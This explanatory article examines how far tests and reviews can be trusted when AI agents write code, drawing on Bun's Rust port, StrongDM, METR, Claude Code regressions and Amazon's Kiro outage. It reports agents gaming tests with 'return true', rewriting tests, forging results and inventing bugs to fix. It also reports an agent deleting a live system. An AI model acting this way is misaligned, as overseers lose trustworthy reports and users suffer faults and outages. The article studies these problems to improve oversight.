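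- An agent left a temporary number in the code, with a comment saying that a later phase would replace it. The number reduced the file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects reached that limit.
- Bun crashed on certain text files with an odd number of bytes, because a Rust function treated the last byte as an error and the Zig function had ignored it.

According to Sumner, most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Such faults are hard to find by reading the two versions side by side, as he and the agents did. A test for the affected case would find the fault easily, but someone has to know which case to test.

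Nineteen regressions is about one per 28,000 lines of the old code, which is impressively low. But the count covers less than two months, because Sumner merged the port on 14 May and published his account on 8 July. Most users didn't have the Rust version by then, since he had held back the official release and they could get it only as a preview.

Anthropic had already put the Rust version of Bun into Claude Code on 17 June. Willison (2026) confirmed this in July by searching his installed copy, where he found the names of 563 Rust files. Sumner says that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". This was a large real-world test, but of only one program, so a fault in a part of Bun that Claude Code doesn't use could have remained hidden.

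The team has kept looking for faults since the merge. Claude has done 11 rounds of security review, and a fuzzer feeds generated input to the parts of Bun that read code and data files. Fuzzing finds crashes well but usually can't detect incorrect output. After 100 billion runs, the fuzzer had led to around 15 pull requests, which Claude wrote and people reviewed.

### Why a port is an easy case

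In a port, the old program defines correct behaviour. If the Rust version gives a different result from the Zig version, the difference is a fault unless someone intended it. An agent that is unsure what a function should do can read or run the original. But when the shop adds gift wrapping, no older version shows whether a discount code should apply to the £3 charge, so a person has to decide. The tests can only check that the code follows that decision.

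Even in a port, someone has to interpret differences in behavior between the old and new versions. One of Bun's tests expected an error when a file contained 25,000 levels of nested data. The test failed because the Rust version used less memory and could read the file. An agent told only to make the tests pass might have made Bun worse just to restore the error.

A faithful port also copies the old program's mistakes. One of the regressions exposed an error in the Zig code that the agents had reproduced exactly. In the old version, a program would have needed millions of file names to trigger the error.

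Bun's developers also kept more of their understanding of the code than they would have if agents had designed and written a new program of the same size. Sumner told the agents to keep the structure of the Zig code, and he says that anyone who understands the original can understand the translation.

Few companies have tests as thorough as Bun's. A company with an old payment system and few tests could record a month of real requests, run them through the old and new versions, and compare the results. That would cover common cases well but probably miss rare ones, such as a refund for a purchase made on 29 February.

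### When the agent writes the tests

For a new feature, the agent often writes both the code and its tests. In the shop's refund code, this function should answer "true" for amounts up to £50 and "false" for larger ones:

```
def can_refund_automatically(amount):
    return True

def test_small_refund():
    assert can_refund_automatically(20)
```

The function approves every refund, and the test passes. A coverage tool would report that the test runs 100% of the code. If someone adds a test requiring approval for an £80 refund, the agent could pass it by writing the proper limit or by making an exception for exactly £80.

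McCarthy (2026) reports in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that agents at his company, StrongDM, used `return true` to pass narrow tests. He also warns that an agent can rewrite a test to match faulty code if the test is stored with that code. The pull request then shows a changed test and passing results, and a busy reviewer may not ask why the test changed.

An honest agent can also write a misleading test. If it writes the test after the code, it may run the code, see a refund of £15 and record £15 as the right answer. If it misunderstood the request, it will probably make the same mistake in both the code and the test, as with the "SPRING 20" vouchers. Adding more tests of this kind produces more passes but not much more reason to trust the code.

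In *How to Build Your Own Software Factory*, Chauhan (2026) recommends running a test for a bug before and after the fix and including the records of both runs in the pull request. The test should fail the first time and pass the second. Chauhan warns that agents will forge test results if they think that is what people want, so the agent shouldn't supply the records itself.

This method exposes a test that passes no matter what the program does, but not a mistaken assumption behind both the test and the fix. In the shop's discount fix, a test using a discount code with a space at the end would fail before the change and pass after it, even though the fix would break voucher codes with a space in the middle.

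Chauhan also wants agents to be able to finish a task without changing anything. He has found that an agent told to fix a bug that doesn't exist may invent one and then repair it. The repair could still pass a before-and-after test, since the agent would have written the test for the problem it invented.

### StrongDM's hidden scenarios

Chauhan helped develop these methods at StrongDM, which sells software that controls who can use a company's systems. The security company Delinea completed its purchase of StrongDM in March 2026 (Ordman, 2026, *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*). StrongDM's AI team began in July 2025 with three people, including Chauhan and McCarthy, the chief technology officer. Its two rules were that people must not write or review code. The team calls its system a software factory.

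People at StrongDM describe what the software should do, and agents write code and test it until it works. To stop the agents from fitting their code to the tests, the team wrote "scenarios", which are stories about someone using the whole product and are often stored outside the codebase. For example, a new accountant might ask for access to the payroll spreadsheet, get it once her manager agrees, and lose it when she moves to marketing.

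In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) compares these scenarios to testing by an outside team. He visited StrongDM in October 2025 and watched simulated employees request access to simulated services.

The team needed those simulations because its product works with other companies' services, which limit how often a customer can call them and might treat thousands of test requests as an attack. It had agents build imitations of Okta, which manages employees' logins, and of Slack, Jira, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. As Willison understood it, the agents worked from each service's public documentation. Jay Taylor, the team's third member, said they also aimed for full compatibility with the most popular public software for connecting to each service.

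With these copies, the team can run thousands of scenarios an hour and try failures that would be dangerous on a live service. StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* explains that the team compares each copy with the real service until it stops finding differences. This is like comparing new code with an older version, except that the reference is someone else's product. It has the same limit, because the team can find differences only in behaviour it has tried. The real service may also change the next day.

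Much of StrongDM's software contains AI agents, which may behave differently each time, so a single pass or fail tells the team little. McCarthy instead uses a measure called satisfaction:

satisfaction = runs that probably satisfied the user ÷ all runs of all scenarios

A language model can judge whether each run of a scenario satisfied the user. If it accepted 9,900 of 10,000 runs, satisfaction would be 99%. The 100 rejected runs might all be slow replies, or they might all be cases in which a dismissed employee could still open the payroll file. The score would be the same, so a company that sells security software also needs rules that must hold in every run.

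### Objections to the software factory

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the same kind of technology writes the code and judges it. The same concern applies to Claude reviewing Claude. Hiding the scenarios stops an agent from copying the answers, but it doesn't help if the coding agent and the judge both misunderstand what "access" should mean. People at StrongDM curate the scenarios, which reduces this problem for the cases the scenarios cover.

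Stanford Law School also cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people or machines aim for it. This can happen with StrongDM's method even though the scenarios are hidden. StrongDM's *The Principles* describes a loop that feeds results back to the agents and runs until the hidden scenarios pass and stay passing. If agents get 100 attempts and learn each time what failed, they can gradually fit their code to scenarios they have never read. The team could reduce the risk by keeping a second set of scenarios that it uses only once, just before release.

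Chauhan concedes much of this. He lists, among the ways a factory can fail, a checker that tests for the wrong thing, an agent that learns to satisfy the tests instead of the user, and a simulated service that stops matching the real one. His advice from May 2026 is also less strict than the team's two rules. He wants agents to submit evidence with each change so a reviewer can judge the result without reading every line, and he wants riskier work to wait for a person.

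Willison's main objection was cost. McCarthy suggested that a team should spend at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models. Willison put this at $20,000 a month and said the method interested him much less at that price.

It is also unclear who is liable when security software fails and no one has read its code. Stanford Law School points out that customers told that software scored well on simulated services have no standard for judging the score. The contract may not protect them, since software companies still disclaim responsibility in much the same words as when people read the code. Stanford Law School expects that engineers who have not read code for years may be unable to explain or repair a failure.

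StrongDM's case also lacks results. McCarthy explains how the factory works but gives no satisfaction score, fault rate or number of incidents. Willison saw working demonstrations, which show that agents could build the products and the simulated services, but not how often the products fail for customers.

### What maintainers thought of code that passed

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested how far a passing result can be trusted when the agent didn't write the tests. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects in which each attempted fix is graded by running tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of those projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes that AI models had written for 95 of the problems, and decided whether they would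 merge each one or ask for changes.

Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 fixes that people had written and the projects had already merged. It didn't tell them who or what had written each change. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose changes maintainers accepted 34% of the time scored 50%.

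Even after this adjustment, the models' scores averaged 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader. Without it, the gap was 35 points. The two gaps imply that maintainers would have merged about 40 of every 100 agent changes that passed the tests, compared with 68 of every 100 human changes. METR summarizes that maintainers wouldn't merge roughly half of the passing agent changes, even allowing for inconsistent reviewers.

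The tests were much better at showing that a change was wrong than that it was right. METR had maintainers review some failed changes for 27 problems, and the grader had rejected a valid fix for only one of them. The sample was small and not random, but it suggests that a team can usually trust a failed test and should be more careful with a pass.

Maintainers rejected changes mainly because they were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, broke other code, or didn't fix the problem. The Decoder emphasises that many of the rejections were for functional errors, not style. The reasons varied by model. More of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changes passed the tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but maintainers also found more passing changes that didn't work properly. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality. GPT-5 was notably weaker than Anthropic's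 models on code quality.

The changes that failed to fix the problem matter even to a team that never reads its code, because users would encounter those faults. Such a team might dismiss the complaints about style.

METR warns against treating the results as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and couldn't respond to the maintainers' comments, whereas a human author normally revises a change after review. Better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. In practice, a repair agent could also fix some of the problems before a person sees them.

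The reviews were artificial in other ways. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks, and they may have recognised some human fixes because the projects had already merged them. METR also told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and later models may do better.

Bun's tests seem to have been a better guide than the tests in METR's study, probably because they covered the whole program and already defined how it should behave. The SWE-bench problems in METR's study require new fixes, and their tests cover only part of what a maintainer cares about. Ordinary product work is more like those problems than like a port such as Bun's.

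### Faults that take months to appear

Some of the problems that maintainers notice don't affect users at first. Dex Horthy, a co-founder of HumanLayer, which sells tools for working with coding agents, stopped reading his agents' code in July 2025. According to Osmani, the experiment lasted about four months. Eventually the agents couldn't solve a problem, and Horthy had to investigate a codebase he no longer knew.

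He explains, according to a summary by the conference organiser AI Engineer, that a test can confirm a fix today but miss a design choice that ties two parts of the program together. A change to one part can then break the other months later. Agents also have to work in that code, so keeping people out of it doesn't avoid the problem. This is one founder's experience with older models, and his company gains if teams decide they need help supervising agents. But it fits METR's finding that code can pass its tests and still fall below a maintainer's standard.

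Osmani suggests doing some of the review before the agent starts, when an engineer can read a 200-line plan instead of searching 2,000 finished lines for the decisions behind them. For the shop's refund code, the plan would state the £50 limit and what should happen above it, and a colleague could correct both in a few minutes. The agent might carry out the plan badly, so Osmani would still have people read code where a fault could break login or billing. He is more willing to leave agents alone with small jobs, such as one Horthy described that runs every night, corrects one kind of bad habit in the code and opens a single pull request short enough to read in the morning.

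## Faults that got through: Claude Code's quality regressions and Amazon's outages

Faults can also get past companies that combine human reviewers, bots and tests. In early 2026 users of Claude Code complained for weeks that it was getting worse, and newspapers linked a series of outages at Amazon to the company's own AI tools. Anthropic published a detailed post-mortem explaining what went wrong and why. Much less is known about Amazon's outages, because the company published only two short replies that disputed the press reports.

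### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the models, which controls what text a model receives and how long it thinks. None of the changes altered the models.

| Change | In effect (2026) | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
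| Old reasoning deleted from sessions left idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Claude forgot things, repeated itself and made odd choices |
| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Code quality fell |

In the first change, Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude's default effort from high to medium. A model usually gives better answers when it thinks for longer, but at high effort Claude sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, Claude was slightly less intelligent and much faster at medium effort on most tasks. Users could still choose high effort, and Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most kept the default. After more complaints, Anthropic made high effort the default again. A reviewer looking for bugs had no reason to object to the change, because the code worked as intended.

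The third change was a system prompt instruction for Claude to write at most 25 words between actions and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested it for several weeks and saw no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic used a broader set of evals and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One eval showed a 3% drop. The system prompt has code owners, but they can't detect a drop of that size by reading a two-sentence instruction.

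A small eval set can't detect it either. Suppose Claude completes 80% of tasks with the old prompt and 77% with the new one. If a team runs 50 tasks with each, the difference typically shifts by about 8 points by chance, which is enough to hide a 3-point drop. To see the drop clearly, the team would need roughly 1,500 runs of each version, or somewhat fewer if it used the same tasks for both. Anthropic suggests that customers start with 20 to 50 tasks, which can reveal a serious failure but not a slight decline.

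The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like one vague decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't tell the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. InfoQ (2026) reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching first towards editing first. Anthropic's post-mortem doesn't confirm all her claims, but her findings fit the symptoms it describes. Anthropic credits users who sent feedback or posted examples that its engineers could reproduce.

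### How the caching fault passed every check

The second change contained an ordinary bug. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the reasons for its earlier edits are available to it on later turns. Anthropic's servers also keep recently used conversations in a temporary store, called a cache, to avoid reprocessing them, and drop them after a period without activity. When a user returns after more than an hour, the servers have to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic meant to reduce that work by deleting the old reasoning once, when the user came back.

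Instead, the code deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Suppose an engineer asks Claude Code to rewrite an online shop's refund code, takes a long lunch and then continues. Claude can still see its edits, but it gradually loses the reasons for them, so it may undo a decision it made ten minutes earlier. The repeated deletions also made the cache useless. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

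Anthropic says the change passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by its own staff. It explains some of these misses better than others.

The bug arose from the interaction between Claude Code's handling of conversations, the interface through which programs use Claude, and the reasoning feature. A reviewer who looked only at Claude Code's repository would see just part of this interaction. Anthropic doesn't say what each reviewer looked at, but its later test of the review bot suggests that missing context was a large part of the problem.

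Anthropic also doesn't explain why the tests passed. To expose the bug, a test would have had to simulate a session that sat idle for an hour and then continued for several turns. A test that stopped after the first turn would have passed, because deleting the old reasoning was correct at that point.

Staff might have noticed the bug in daily use if not for two unrelated experiments. One, on how messages queue, ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning, which hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

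### What the review bot found later

Anthropic then ran Code Review on the faulty pull requests again. The bot found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to the other repositories it needed for complete context, but not when it used the older Opus 4.6.

This is evidence that a better model helps, but Anthropic doesn't report what Opus 4.7 finds without the extra repositories, so we can't tell how much they contributed. Anthropic presumably thinks they matter, because it is adding support for them to Code Review. Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April, three weeks after the faulty change, so customers couldn't have used it to review that change when it was made. The re-run also covered a known bug, and Anthropic doesn't say how often the bot found it or how many false alarms it raised.

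Anthropic now runs a broad set of evals on each model for every change to the system prompt, and keeps measuring what individual lines do. It has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit, and has told its coding agents to limit model-specific changes to the model they are meant for. The length limit was part of the preparation for Opus 4.7, but it also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

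Any change that could make Claude less intelligent now also goes through a broader set of evals, a waiting period and a gradual release. More of Anthropic's staff will use exactly the version that customers have. These measures don't include another human approver, which makes sense because several people had already reviewed the caching change.

### An agent deletes a live system at Amazon

In Amazon's first case, an agent acted directly on a live system. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business, makes a coding agent called Kiro. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro make changes in mid-December. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour interruption of a system customers use.

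According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who ran them. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

Amazon replied on its website that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected only one service in one region, Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, and that no customers had contacted the company about it. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts by default. Afterwards Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production.

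The Financial Times reported a second incident, involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon says on its website that the claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false". But in a statement to The Decoder, the company mentioned safeguards introduced after "these events", in the plural, and it had also said that the second incident didn't affect a customer-facing AWS service. Perhaps something went wrong in an internal system, but there isn't enough public evidence to tell.

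### The retail outages and the disputed sign-off rule

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week in March. During one of them, shoppers couldn't check out, open their accounts or see prices for six hours. An internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents over several months. The newspaper saw two versions of the document and reported that someone deleted that reference before a meeting about the outages.

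Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure, reportedly told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denies requiring this.

Amazon also says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company adds that its systems let the engineer's error spread further than it should have, and that the Financial Times corrected some of its first claims.

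Other outlets soon described a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 of Amazon's most important retail systems (The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*). Engineers had to get two reviews and document their changes before releasing them, according to NDTV, which cites Business Insider. If this rule covers all changes to those systems, whether or not AI helped to write them, Amazon could have introduced it and still truthfully denied making a special rule for engineers who use AI.

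| | What both accounts accept | What they dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Engineers were using Kiro, and one had permissions that were too broad | Whether Kiro was a cause, and whether the interruption was "brief" or lasted 13 hours |
| Retail outages, March 2026 | Several outages occurred within a week, and one involved bad advice from an AI tool | Whether AI-assisted changes contributed to the others |
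| Senior sign-off | Staff discussed the outages at a meeting | Whether AI-assisted changes need a senior engineer's approval |

In the December case, the reports point to broad permissions and a missing second approval, not faulty code. Amazon is right that an engineer or an ordinary script could have done the same damage with those permissions. But an engineer would probably have hesitated before deleting a live system, so Kiro's decision also mattered. Amazon responded by requiring peer review, which suggests that it too saw the lack of a second reviewer as a weakness.

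The cause of the retail outages is less clear. Amazon attributed the long outage to "a software code deployment", so a code change was probably at fault. Nobody has published who or what wrote that code, or who approved it. In the wiki incident, the problem was bad advice and a system that let one mistake spread.

### How many faults get past three checks

Both companies had several safeguards. The protection these safeguards provide together depends more on whether they miss the same faults than on how good each one is.

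Suppose a company's changes contain 1,000 faults, and each change goes through a review bot, a colleague and a set of tests, each of which misses 20% of faults. If the misses are independent, the bot misses 200 faults, the colleague misses 40 of those, and the tests miss 8 of those 40, so 0.8% of the faults escape. If all three miss the same faults, 200 escape, or 20%, because the colleague and the tests catch nothing that the bot missed.

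Most companies are probably somewhere in between. In the middle row below, every check misses the same 100 faults, and each independently misses another 100 of the remaining 900, so each still misses 20% overall.

| How the misses overlap | Faults that escape three checks | Faults that escape after a fourth check of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all, except by chance | 8 | About 2 |
| Half of each check's misses are common to all | About 101 | About 100 |
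| Completely | 200 | 200 |

In the middle row, a fourth check of the same kind stops about one more fault. A check that finds only half of all faults, but is as likely to find the hidden ones as any others, would stop about 50 more. A company that already has three checks should therefore look for one that works differently, even if it is less accurate.

The caching bug passed many of Anthropic's checks, but that does not prove the checks shared a blind spot. Every escaped defect, including the 8 that escape when the misses are independent, has passed every check. The reasons Anthropic gives for the misses are better evidence.

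Missing context is one reason checks fail together. If the information needed to recognise a fault is in another repository, a bot and a person who see only one repository may both miss it. The outdated wiki could have had the same effect at Amazon, since the AI tool's advice would have looked correct to a reviewer who checked it against the same page.

Using the same model for several checks is another, and so is letting one agent write both the code and its tests. Opus 4.6 didn't find the caching bug in the re-run, so additional reviewers using the same model might have missed it too.

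Checks can also fail together because a reviewer trusts an earlier check. In the example, the bot misses 200 faults, and a careful colleague would miss 40 of those. If the colleague instead skims every change the bot has passed, including those that contain the 200 faults, and so misses 60% of the faults, 120 get through. Wu describes reviewers who skimmed the code and relied on the bot, which fits this pattern, but neither Anthropic nor Amazon says that this contributed to its faults.

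A company can measure how often its checks miss the same faults by planting faults, as Anthropic's security team does to test its review agents. Suppose it plants 100 faults and each of three checks misses 20. If the checks were independent, about one fault would get past all three. If 15 do, the company needs a check that uses different information or a different kind of check.

### What another signature would have caught

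The December interruption is the strongest argument for requiring a second approval. A colleague who saw that Kiro was about to delete a live system would probably have stopped it, or at least asked why. But the colleague has to see the action just before it happens. If they only approve an engineer's access to production, the agent can still delete something an hour later.

A senior engineer might have known that the wiki was out of date. But a sign-off rule for AI-written code wouldn't have covered that incident, because Amazon says AI wrote none of the code. A rule for AI-assisted changes might have covered it, if the engineer making the change had mentioned that the advice came from an AI tool.

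Another approval would probably have done little to prevent Claude Code's quality regressions. People had already reviewed the caching change. The lower reasoning effort was a product decision that a second approver might well have supported, and the harm from the length limit appeared only in a broader set of evals.

Sign-off also takes senior engineers' time, and there is no published figure for how much it would take at Amazon. A hypothetical department might have 100 junior and mid-level engineers and 20 senior ones. If each of the 100 makes four AI-assisted changes a day, and each change takes 15 minutes to read, reviewing them all takes 100 hours a day, or five hours per senior engineer. If only changes to critical systems need approval, and these are a tenth of the total, each senior engineer spends half an hour a day. A rule based on the importance of the system, like the reported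 reset, therefore takes much less of their time than one that covers every AI-assisted change.

Amazon may have fewer people to do this work. It cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January, and several engineers told the Financial Times that they had to deal with more urgent incidents each day as a result. Amazon disputes that the job cuts caused more outages (Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages*). Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, objects that mandatory peer review requires the people Amazon has been laying off. Quinn advises companies on their AWS bills and often criticizes AWS, but he is right that requiring reviews won't achieve much if engineers don't have time to do them.

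Under that pressure, people may approve code without reading it. At Meta, naming an extra reviewer for risky diffs raised the time people spent looking at the code by less than 1%. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) reports that Amazon's top security engineer thinks human approval breaks down with repetition because people are inconsistent. Counting approvals wouldn't reveal whether reviewers had read the code. In October, Terkowitz told Amazon's engineers in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (2026) that counts of code changes and reviews are deeply flawed measures because they are disconnected from what matters.

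Sign-off works best for rare actions that are hard to undo. The online shop could give its agent an account that can't delete the live order database, and require a person to approve each exception after seeing exactly what the agent would delete. That might happen twice a year, so the approver would have time to read the request and be unlikely to approve it out of habit. For an ordinary code change, the shop would probably gain more from releasing it to a few customers first and limiting how far one mistake can spread than from requiring sign-off.
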